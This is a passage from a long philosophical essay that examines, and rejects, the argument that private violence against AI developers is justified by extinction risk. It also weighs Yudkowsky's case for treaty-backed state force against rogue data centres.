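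Hardly anyone in the AI safety community endorses this argument. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a post by one of its members, attributes the argument almost entirely to people who already dislike the community and want to embarrass it. If Daniel Moreno-Gama wrote the document that police found on him, he is an exception, though his lawyer says he was psychotic at the time.

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

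1. Advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction.
2. Identifiable people are causing it.
3. People may use force to defend others when the force is necessary and proportionate.
4. Violence against those people would reduce the risk of extinction.
5. Therefore such violence is permissible.

Most critics who make this argument reject its conclusion and use it to discredit the belief in extinction risk, or to suggest that nobody should express that belief in public. Yudkowsky ridicules this inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he also published after the attack. Whether a superintelligence can kill everyone depends on how such a machine would work, not on what a violent person might conclude from the answer. He is right, but this point doesn't show someone who believes in the danger where the argument goes wrong.

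The list also has a gap. It allows only necessary force, and no premise says that violence is necessary.

### A threat that is uncertain and perhaps years away

The law usually lets people defend themselves by force only against an imminent attack. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law review article, argues for dropping this requirement because it forbids force even when force is a person's only defence. If a kidnapper has told his prisoner that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance of escape is to hit him on Wednesday while he sleeps, few people would say she must wait.

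Believers in extinction risk could say the same about a superintelligence, but unlike the prisoner, they still have lawful alternatives to violence. Stop AI's necessity defence faces the same difficulty. If the danger need not be imminent, the argument depends entirely on showing that nothing short of violence would help, which is harder the further away the danger is.

It is also unclear how sure a defender has to be. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that self-defence always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet almost nobody who writes about it discusses how much evidence it requires. Most standard examples stipulate that the attacker will kill.

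The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes an exception that the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes. A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask to use the phone. She reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. McMahan nevertheless thinks others may use force against her, not the twin, because he has done nothing wrong.

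Someone who attacked an AI researcher because of a mistaken forecast would be in the same position as the homeowner, who recognised a face, but would have a much weaker excuse because experts dispute the prediction he relied on.

### Whether AI developers are liable to force

Philosophers call a person liable to a harm if he has no right against it in the circumstances. A man who is trying to murder his neighbour is liable to the force needed to stop him. An innocent bystander keeps his rights, so only a far greater benefit, such as saving several other lives, could justify harming him.

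They disagree about what makes someone liable. The table shows how three of their accounts apply to a careful driver whose car goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian, and to a person the wind blows down a well towards someone at the bottom.

| What makes a person liable | The driver | The falling person |
|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for the threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| Posing the threat, with or without blame (Judith Jarvis Thomson) | Liable | Liable |
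| Being morally responsible for the threat (McMahan) | Liable, because she knew that driving is risky | Not liable |

Unlike the murderer, many AI developers think their systems will be safe, or that leaving the work to others would be worse. Saba Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people "minimally responsible" if they had good grounds for thinking a risky activity harmless but were wrong.

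The company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had heard of the danger, and on McMahan's account awareness of a risk counts against them. But liability comes in degrees, and several philosophers think that the less blameworthy a person is, the less harm others may do to him, although Jonathan Quong rejects this. McMahan's account also requires the person to pose a real and unjust threat, and people dispute whether any developer does.

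If a catastrophe happened, an AI would do the killing, and the developers would have contributed from a distance. Some philosophers hold that only people who pose a threat directly are liable to be killed. The objection that each engineer contributes too little to matter is weak. The encyclopedia gives the example of 110 helpers who each pour a litre of water into a bath in which somebody is drowning a victim. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, yet many people think the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

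The example assumes that stopping one helper would let the victim escape, but AI work would continue without any particular engineer. So who is liable can't be settled separately from whether violence would achieve anything.

People who fear delays to AI can make the same argument. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI development have threatened its opponents or called for violence against them, on the theory that AI can cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is a murderer. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so they too can claim that an enormous number of lives is at stake. If anyone may use violence based on their own forecast, campaigners and developers can each consider the other a legitimate target.

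An attacker would also be claiming to act for eight billion people who have not asked him to. Some philosophers think a defender needs the consent of the people he defends, or at least must not act against their refusal. This objection is weaker than it looks, because many philosophers think it is enough for one victim to be willing. On a stricter view, the defender only has to avoid counting the benefit to those who refuse, and the remaining benefit would still be very large.

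### Necessity and the chance of success

Defensive force must be proportionate, so nobody may kill to prevent a slap. But almost any harm looks proportionate if it would save humanity. Émile Torres has roughly this worry about the field's beliefs. Nearly all the restraint on violence then has to come from the requirements that it be necessary and have a sufficient chance of success.

To judge whether force is necessary, a defender has to compare the available ways of averting the threat, including how likely each is to work. Suppose that killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance. Most people would accept that killing him is necessary. If breaking his arm had a 70 per cent chance, they might not.

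Someone who despairs of a treaty on AI might give it only a 2 per cent chance. That would be an argument for violence only if violence had a better chance of success and did not reduce the treaty's chances.

Yudkowsky denies that unlawful violence can prevent the catastrophe. He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because an AI built in another country could kill people just as easily. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, the owners would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. No single researcher holds an essential secret, so someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. He contrasts this with campaigns against coal-fired power stations, where each success leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's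 death rather than save 5 per cent of the people.

He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. A commenter objected that an attacker wouldn't recognise himself in this, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the attacker believes his target is driving the race. The commenter suggested a parent who kills smokers so that a daughter's cancer won't return. That comparison is better, because the attacker has noticed a real connection but based a hopeless plan on it.

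The premise that violence would reduce the risk is easiest to defend as a claim about delay. One commenter, defending lawful local campaigns and not violence, thought that closing a leading laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on safety research. A defender of violence could make the same argument, but would have to show that an attack gains time without making those laws less likely.

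*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, describes several ways in which attacks could raise the risk. Leaders who feared for their lives might speed up to reach safety through technological superiority. Payment companies and venues might refuse to deal with safety organisations, and laboratories might cite security to classify their research and cancel outside audits. These are predictions of uncertain likelihood, but a person planning an attack has to justify it, and he can't know that they are unlikely.

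Some people feel that resistance can be right even when it is hopeless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man surrounded by killers who has a few bullets left and no chance of survival. It seems harsh to say that he must submit because shooting would be pointless. Some philosophers argue that he can still defend his honour, or that fighting back is a fitting protest. A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually* made a similar point about AI, writing that many people see dignity in going down in a "futile blaze of glory", though the reader saw honour in not doing so.

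The surrounded man shoots people who are trying to kill him at that moment, whereas an attack on an AI company would harm people who do not intend to kill anyone. His shooting also cannot make his situation worse, but an attack by an AI campaigner could ruin the chances of everyone still working on a peaceful solution.

### A toy calculation

People who think in expected values may still feel that the stakes outweigh all this. Suppose that someone believes a violent act would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which is one chance in 100,000. Among 8 billion people, this equals

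8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 expected lives.

Next to a single victim, that number seems overwhelming. But suppose there is an even chance that the act would instead raise the risk by 0.002 points, for example because governments stopped listening to campaigners. A rise of that size costs 160,000 expected lives, so the total becomes

0.5 × 80,000 − 0.5 × 160,000 = −40,000.

With this chance of a backfire included, the act that seemed to save the population of a small city would instead lose half that many lives in expectation. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of a backfire.

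| Chance that the act raises the risk | Expected lives saved or lost |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56,000 saved |
| One in three | None |
| 50 per cent | 40,000 lost |
| 75 per cent | 100,000 lost |

Nobody can estimate any of these inputs as precisely as the calculation requires. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction spans ten percentage points, which is 10,000 times the supposed benefit. In practice, whoever does the calculation decides the answer by choosing the numbers. Citing the eight billion lives at stake doesn't help, because that number multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible good.

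One LessWrong user tried to avoid the problem by assuming that extinction is certain, so that any act that might prevent it is worth trying. If extinction were otherwise certain, no act could make it more likely. But if the chance of extinction is 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent chance of survival amounts to 80 million expected lives, and an act that halved that chance would lose 40 million of them. Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, wants a treaty, and on his own estimates anything that made one less likely would do terrible harm.

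The unilateralist's curse makes matters worse, since whoever acts on such a calculation will probably be the person whose numbers are most mistaken.

### Deontological bars

So far the case against violence has depended partly on what violence leads to. Many people in the AI safety community also believe in **deontological bars**, their phrase for rules that nobody may break even when breaking them seems to have better results.

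Yudkowsky defended such rules in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), long before anyone had attacked an AI company. He describes humans as running on "corrupted hardware". Evolution may have shaped people to seize power sincerely believing they are doing it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, feeling that a violent act is righteous is poor evidence that it would do any good. He therefore proposes rules such as not murdering "even for the good of the tribe".

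The odd wording is deliberate, because if a rule forbade only murders that *seem* to benefit the tribe, each murderer would say that his really does.

Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. Yudkowsky suggests replying that a human being with corrupted hardware can never have that certainty. He then admits that this feels like a dodge, because people can be forced into such choices. He also admits that his rule is still consequentialist, since the reason to follow it is that people who don't follow it do terrible things. He would not bind a well-designed AI by it.

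His rule therefore depends on what happens when people follow or ignore it, rather than on the results of any particular act. Someone could object that his own judgement is unusually reliable, but the rule exists for people who make that claim. *Ethical Injunctions*, a companion essay, discusses the same puzzle of acts that people should avoid even when the acts seem right.

One LessWrong user also thought it suspicious that the limits Yudkowsky derived from distrust of his own judgement matched the laws and customs of his society so closely. Another pointed out that people inherited these prohibitions through culture and evolution rather than reasoning their way to them. Neither point is a reason to drop the rule against murder, since a rule can have a good justification that played no part in its origin. But they do suggest that Yudkowsky has given a reason to keep the rule without explaining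 why most people feel bound by it.

Mowshowitz writes that political violence is never acceptable and that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". His only exception is the state's enforcement of the law, and he doesn't try to derive the rule. Some readers answered that states began in violence and that rebels against corrupt ones have needed it. Similarly, a LessWrong user once asked whether resistance fighters under the Nazis had acted horribly. These are fair objections to a rule for all times and places, but they hardly apply to campaigners in a working democracy. A rule without exceptions is also practical, because a frightened person can follow it without estimating anything.

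### Scott Alexander's search for a general rule

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to work out where deontological bars come from. He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Somebody always thinks the present leader is a disaster, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts. Alexander adds that a would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even if he is right, he should hold back, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to do the same.

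This suggests a general rule that people should act only in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. Alexander then looks for counterexamples to the rule and to each one that replaces it.

- **Disarmament.** If every country abolished its army, war would end. If Ukraine alone did so, the result would be a disaster. He tries a narrower rule, that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works.
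- **Misinformation.** No working norm stops people from posting mild falsehoods online, so the narrower rule would let him exaggerate on his blog for a good charity. He thinks it should not.
- **The camp guard.** Suppose a man could become a concentration camp guard and be only 90 per cent as brutal as his colleagues. The norm against such work has already collapsed around him, and taking the job would reduce suffering. Most people think he should refuse it anyway.

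The best rule Alexander finds is to avoid anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so far that you would be following it while your enemy takes advantage. This rule handles the Ukraine and blog cases, but he concedes that it would still let the guard take the job, and that he can't say how large a disadvantage must be before someone may break a norm.

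Alexander mainly asked whether people may work with the less reckless AI companies, and whether they may run mass campaigns that attract violent hangers-on. He tentatively thinks that neither side is breaking a bar. His formula rules out violence more clearly, because it would be a catastrophe if everyone who feared somebody else's project attacked it, and because the norm against killing opponents still works.

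The companies have not been assassinating their critics, so a critic who refrains from killing them isn't letting them kill him without retaliation. That is true even if, as a would-be attacker might argue, the companies broke the norms first by gambling with everyone's lives. Alexander also considers people who are eager to declare a norm dead. He says that even if one of the attempts on President Trump's life had succeeded, it would not have licensed Republicans to retaliate. By the same reasoning, neither one attack on Altman nor an investor's call for violence against the AI critic Gary Marcus, which Marcus has reported, shows that the rule has lapsed.

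A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that whether a prohibition of this kind applies should depend on the beliefs of the person acting. Working for an AI company might be prohibited for someone who thinks it will probably cause a catastrophe, but not for a colleague who sincerely thinks it won't. If the colleague is wrong, critics should say so, and not accuse him of breaking a rule that binds only people who share their beliefs.

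This helps explain why a developer is not simply a murderer. It doesn't excuse an attacker, because he intends to hurt somebody whatever he believes about AI. But if only beliefs matter, an engineer can stay within the rules by choosing not to think about where his work may lead. The proposal would be fairer, though harder to apply, if it also covered beliefs he has deliberately avoided forming.

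### The LessWrong question about the taboo

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked why violence against AI laboratories, cyber-attacks and other efforts to disrupt AI progress were taboo when they seemed to follow from the beliefs of people like Yudkowsky.

One person answered this argument by asking why ethical vegans, who think factory farms torture vast numbers of animals, don't turn to violence, and why anyone would expect a different answer about AI. Few people conclude that vegans who don't attack farmers are only pretending to care. The comparison shows that critics apply the demand for violence selectively, though it doesn't prove that either group is consistent.

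Several answers were about what would follow an act of violence. People tend to imagine their own act but not the response to it. One user compared the likely result to the Troubles in Northern Ireland and thought nobody would work out how to make AI safe in such conditions, because each side would be building AI weapons to defeat the other. Another warned that research would go underground. A third noted that someone who openly advocates violence is telling opponents that they may use it against him.

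One answer to this argument was that people who think their case is an exception are nearly always wrong. Of the answers given, it best supports a rule against violence, rather than a forecast of what violence would do. It applies to everyone, including people with good arguments, and they can accept it and still believe in the danger.

The dissenters were not convinced. The person who asked the question kept returning to expected value and argued that people act on imperfect knowledge all the time. This user said that violence need only slow the laboratories, not stop them, to give treaties time to work. Somebody replied that even a very successful cyber-attack might gain a week and set diplomacy back by years. Both were guessing, but the reply at least considered the harm an attack could do. One cynical user suggested that people in the community avoid the subject so that they can't be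 held responsible when violence happens.

Another user doubted that violence would work at present but didn't want the public to rule it out, reasoning that companies are under more pressure to prevent harm when they don't know how people might react. This amounts to keeping violence available as a threat. PauseAI US says that it never makes threats. Such a commitment has to be public, because even a vague threat frightens ordinary employees, whether or not anyone means to carry it out.

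Some users wanted no discussion of violence at all. One argued that people who think violence is bad don't want the idea to spread, and people who think it is good would be foolish to plan it on a well-known website. That may be sensible advice about planning, but a ban on discussing the moral question, like Stop AI's forum rule, leaves troubled people without an answer.

### Is "it would not work" enough?

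After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky wrote that one analysis, that violence would not work, "answers for all". He accepted that campaigners may also be good people with morals, but thought some readers would find that unconvincing. Many people found his emphasis disturbing, since saying that violence would fail does not reassure listeners that the speaker would oppose it if it could succeed.

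Some critics asked on Twitter whether he would approve of terrorism if it could stop AI. According to a commenter on his essay, he said no and linked to the 2008 essay. This didn't satisfy the commenter, who argued that when listeners expect to hear that terrorism is wrong and get a long argument about its effectiveness, they notice that the speaker no longer follows the moral rules they know, and they can't tell what he might do next. The commenter was not sure how to prove that ordinary goodness still applies at the end of the world, and wished somebody would write the proof.

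Mowshowitz thinks the complaint is unfair. He says nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, so people concentrate on the part that isn't obvious. He finds it absurd to accuse a person of favouring murder for giving one good reason against it instead of another. Other members of the community took a similar position for a practical reason. They said that attacking Altman was evil for all the usual reasons, but that saying so would not persuade somebody already considering terrorism.

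They may be right about such a person. Someone who has decided that survival outweighs every rule won't listen to a rule, but he may still listen to evidence that his plan would fail. That evidence restrains him only while he believes it. In his own writing on pivotal acts, Yudkowsky imagines a group with an AI powerful enough for drastic action to succeed. If the only objection to drastic action were that it would fail, the objection would not apply to that group.

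*Terrorism is bad actually* gives three reasons against terrorism. The first is moral, which the author calls obvious and discusses only briefly. The second is that civilisation depends on settling disputes with words, which lets even a weak person win against a powerful one when the truth is on their side. The third is that terrorism fails in practice, largely because people punish it to protect that arrangement. One reader objected that successful terrorists are called something else, such as liberators, so the record of failure partly reflects labelling. Another thought the moral reason was the only real one.

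The social reason is useful because it connects the other two. Violence damages something people value for itself, and their anger at the damage is part of why violence fails. The social reason also applies when an attack would succeed, since others would learn from the success. But a speaker with time for only one sentence should say that the attack was wrong. The public, and certainly the victim, needs to hear that more than a prediction about the attack's effects.

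### The FTX precedent

The community had already faced the question of harm done for a good cause when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the largest donors to effective altruism, and his FTX Future Fund paid for work on AI safety. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His customers had lost billions of dollars, and he might have justified some of that harm to himself by the good his donations would do.

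Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* says that the philosopher William MacAskill and others resigned from managing the Future Fund, citing fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that paid for it. MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that a clear-thinking member of the movement should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He linked to earlier writings by himself and others to show that this position was not new.

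Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) questioned how a movement with origins in utilitarianism could accurately claim to emphasise common-sense moral constraints. The doubt is reasonable, because utilitarians keep a constraint only as long as they think it leads to better outcomes. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay is some evidence in the movement's favour, although he was writing for a neighbouring community. In it he mentions that he doesn't steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects, an example very close to the FTX case 14 years later.

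The reaction to FTX has limits as a precedent for rejecting violence. It came after the fraud had failed, when the movement had little left to lose by condemning it. The test would have been harder if Bankman-Fried had got away with it and was still paying for safety research. It is also uncertain how far he acted for the cause rather than for himself, and the corrupted hardware that Yudkowsky describes would make it hard even for Bankman-Fried to know. Plenty of people had written the rule down, but MacAskill's explanation for why it didn't stop Bankman-Fried was that he must have thought he was above such considerations.

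## State force and private force

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects all political violence except the state's enforcement of the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky's position depends on the same exception, because he condemns attacks on AI companies but wants governments to ban superintelligence and to use their armed forces, if necessary, against anyone who builds it anyway. Some critics call this position inconsistent, and others call it dangerous.

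### The TIME article

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME that month, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient.

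If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of one.

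Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how likely extinction is. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of the world's eight billion people, and an airstrike would remove the danger from a rogue data centre. If the data centre has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, leaving it alone would kill 800 million people in expectation, so the strike saves lives on average only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 20 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the limit falls to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is roughly certain, and on that estimate no risk of war is too high. Counting future generations would raise all these limits.

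### How people read the article

Vice's headline, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", is blunt but close to what Yudkowsky wrote about priorities. Other readers went beyond what he wrote. Perkins, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes". A Futurism report quotes his sentence correctly, but its web address contains the words "bomb datacenters", a phrase he never used.

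Yudkowsky replied within two days that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by a country whose data centre the allies had destroyed with conventional weapons, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The text of the article supports his account. But critics had another reason to associate him with nuclear strikes. Weeks earlier, on the Bankless podcast, he had described an imagined world that survived, in which the United States and China agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a computing cluster. He later withdrew the remark.

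Yudkowsky acknowledged that his proposal involved force. In a note added to the TIME article, he wrote that anyone who calls for a law is calling for people who break it to go to jail, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He thought it dishonest to hide this. But he argued that "violence" in ordinary speech usually means unlawful force. A man who hates his city's planning rules may not shoot the councillor who enforces them, and he misuses the word if he defends himself by calling the councillor violent. Yudkowsky added that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force right, and allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid on a federal arsenal in 1859.

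After the attack on Sam Altman's home, the podcast host Liron Shapira defended the article in a debate with the AI engineer John Alioto, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Shapira compared a proposed treaty to a tree of possibilities. On one branch, somebody breaks the treaty and an airstrike follows, but he thinks it is misleading to describe the whole proposal as a call for violence because of that branch. Any proposal for a strictly enforced law also includes the possibility that somebody breaks it and is met with force.

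Yudkowsky himself complicated this defence when he wrote in his note that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. If he is right, a supporter of the treaty can't rely on the hope that nobody will break it, and has to justify the airstrike itself.

### The argument of April 2026

Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's joke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a boy he took this to mean that government is simply violence. He now thinks this overlooks the importance of predictability. In a well-run state, people know who may use force and under what rules, and they can avoid it by paying their taxes. The rules may be unjust, and a bullet does the same harm whoever fires it, but people can plan their lives around a few known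 sources of force, which they can't do with strangers who each decide whom to punish.

The rest of his argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to work everywhere.
2. Private attacks can't stop a worldwide activity.
3. An agreement among states, backed by force, could.
4. Private attacks make that agreement less likely.

To support the first step, he sorts dangers by how far they reach. A product that endangers only willing customers is a matter between them and the company. If a product harms bystanders, as cigarettes do, cities and countries can make their own rules. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, only international negotiation is enough.

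His case for the second step is mostly that the industry would replace any person or company it lost. If a government ruined one company, for example, that company's rivals would buy the chips instead, since Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. He is just as sceptical of lawful measures that cover only one country. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them the ban would not protect them from a superintelligence built abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules.

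The agreement he wants would move the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He thinks states could manage this because they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite hating each other. One commenter replied that the first test ban treaty would not have happened without the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that AI has caused no comparable scare. Another thought AI would be harder to control because it is so profitable. Both objections make the third step less certain than the second, but neither makes private attacks more useful.

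On the fourth step, Yudkowsky argues that attacks scare people and that they are right to be scared. He thinks society is sensible to penalise a faction that seems to benefit from violence, because otherwise its leaders could send assassins and then disown them. He also notes that some supporters of faster AI development taunt campaigners for not being violent. He reasons that they would be unlikely to do this if they expected violence to hurt AI companies more than it hurt the campaigners. The taunts are evidence of what these supporters believe, but they may be mistaken. A commenter also pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point as him.

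Someone who accepts these steps can consistently support an airstrike on a rogue data centre and condemn a firebomb, even if they don't believe in deontological bars. The airstrike would come after states had announced a rule and warned the offender, and it would protect a ban that was working elsewhere. A firebomb in San Francisco enforces no rule and leaves every other data centre running.

Supporters of state force don't accept every use of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, favours an internationally agreed halt. It concludes that a world where states hold each other back by sabotage, roughly the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describes, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

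Predictability can't be the whole difference between state and private force. A protection racket can also be predictable, since a shopkeeper who knows the rates and pays on time avoids a beating. Yudkowsky partly deals with this by saying that force should come from "specially licensed sources", but he doesn't explain who may grant the licence.

### Parliament's war with Charles I

One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument for identifying it with the state. When the English Parliament went to war with Charles I in 1642, both sides belonged to the state. In the commenter's view, Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the Crown was violating, not because of its official standing.

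States can also make violence less predictable. A Russian reader described laws so broad that everybody breaks at least one, so nobody can avoid lawful force by behaving well, and officials can punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law.

The first commenter concluded that people without recourse will try to defend themselves, and that nobody should expect or even hope that sane people in that position will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

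Yudkowsky can accept the history, because he limits his claim to well-functioning states and his remark about John Brown shows that he doesn't think legality settles every case. The better reply is that the commenter's own test rules out attacks on AI companies. Parliament could name the rules it was defending, and most of its subjects already knew them. The leaders of the American Revolution, another of the commenters' examples, also claimed rights that English law had recognised. Someone who kills an AI researcher breaks the norm against murder and can't appeal to an established norm against building advanced AI, because campaigners are still trying to establish one.

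The Russian reader's experience also suggests that violence may be a mistake even under a lawless government. The reader says that before the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russian dissidents broadly agreed that the regime was better at violence than they were, and that ordinary people would never support them if they started the violence.

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't answer the question of principle, whether authority comes from holding an office or from keeping to shared norms. But the commenter's conclusion depends on the factual claim that people who fear AI have no recourse. That claim is false in countries with elections, courts and a free press, though the recourse may be too slow.

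### Countries that never signed

A treaty normally creates no duties for a state that hasn't agreed to it. *Article I* of a draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea acquired them after leaving it. The world has survived those exceptions so far, but a ban on superintelligence can't allow any exceptions if one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.

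Alioto pressed this point on Shapira, who had spoken of enforcing a treaty against a violator. Alioto objected that the TIME article also covers countries outside the agreement and makes no exception for allies or for the people who work in data centres. He asked whether the coalition would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin whatever the consequences. Alioto reads the article correctly, and Shapira's comparison with ordinary law works much less well for a state that refused to sign the treaty than for one that signed and cheated.

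Yudkowsky concedes that a strike on such a state would be extraordinary, but he cites as precedent Israel's destruction of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The strike shows that a country can bomb a dangerous facility without starting a wider war, but it is a poor legal precedent because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, so Israel wasn't enforcing a treaty of its own. Some historians think the strike pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme.

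The two draft treaties treat non-members differently. Under the draft described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members don't have to enforce the ban against non-members, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The draft from the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies goes further. Its *Article XII* invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and authorises pre-emptive "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that it is working towards a superintelligence or is about to. A dispute-settlement procedure is meant to keep such actions rare.

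Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a data centre that might produce a dangerous AI in a few years is far from an imminent attack. States that bombed one would struggle to show that the threat was imminent, just as a private person who claimed to be defending humanity would.

The Security Council offers a better legal route, because it can authorise force against a country that has signed no treaty. It can also make rules for all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. If the great powers wanted a ban on superintelligence, they could probably agree on a resolution against North Korea, but Russia could veto one against itself.

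In that case Yudkowsky would have to rely on predictability alone. A strike on Russia might well be unlawful, but Russia would know the rule beforehand and could avoid the strike by not building the data centre. This is one reason he wants governments to be explicit. He imagines diplomats telling North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that it must shut down its data centre or lose it. So the force he defends is better described as force that a coalition of governments announces in advance than as lawful force.

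People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether powerful countries may impose a rule on a country that rejected it. Whether those powerful countries would identify the right target is a factual question, and the record is not reassuring. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

### When the law refuses to act

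Another commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought technology companies were rich enough to block any effective law, and asked, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" The commenter also asked whether any fundamental moral principle makes violence by private individuals always wrong.

The worry about governments has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist. But this doesn't mean that companies control the outcome. California and the European Union have passed laws that bind AI companies, though neither comes close to a ban. Yudkowsky was surprised that politicians listened to him about chip exports, and wrote that some are more sensible than he had believed.

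Another participant in the discussion gave the commenter a good practical answer. If governments treat AI as a military priority, private attackers would have to overcome the armed forces of the United States, China and any other country that protects its AI industry, which is much harder than winning votes. The more completely companies have captured a government, the more force it will use to protect them. Such a government would also quickly help them rebuild after an attack.

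People also have more options when legislators won't act than the commenter's question suggests. Employees can refuse to work on a dangerous system or tell the public about it, and campaigners can block a door and accept the penalty.

None of this settles the question of principle. Someone who accepts a deontological bar against murder has an answer to the commenter, but it doesn't come from Yudkowsky's essay. Whether companies have captured a government, though, is an empirical question, and an election can change the answer.

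### Readers who despair of governments

Other critics doubt that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force restrains the people who most need restraining. In 2023 Perkins predicted that talk of this kind would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI, reasoning that intense belief leads to such acts. Three years later prosecutors accused Daniel Moreno-Gama of trying to kill Altman. The prediction deserves some credit, but one alleged attack is weak evidence that such talk causes violence.

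Alioto didn't blame Shapira for other people's crimes, but he found it odd that people who can trace every step from today's AI to the end of the world can't see how talk of airstrikes might affect a reader. He advised them to imitate Carl Sagan, the astronomer who argued publicly against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weather Underground, which planted bombs.

He and Shapira also discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of mentioning airstrikes. Yudkowsky replied that vague threats start wars. He cited Hitler, who misjudged whether Britain would fight for Poland, and Saddam Hussein, who misjudged the response to his invasion of Kuwait. That is a good reason for diplomats to speak plainly once a treaty exists, but a weaker one for a magazine article published years earlier. His other reason, that citizens should know the consequences of a policy before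 they support it, applies better to an article.

A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky about AI but has given up on governments is harder to dissuade from violence. He has read that only states can save his family, and he is sure they won't. He thinks a treaty is already lost, so the warning that violence would make one less likely means little to him. Yudkowsky himself was close to this despair in 2023. In a note to the TIME article, he wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal and added, "I expect that we all die."

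An attack would still be wrong and would not stop AI work in other countries, but these points may not restrain him. Yudkowsky addressed this reader better in 2026, when he described a treaty as difficult but possible and spoke directly to young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. When campaigners tell frightened people that politics is hopeless, they take away one of those people's reasons to stay peaceful, even if the campaigners also condemn violence.

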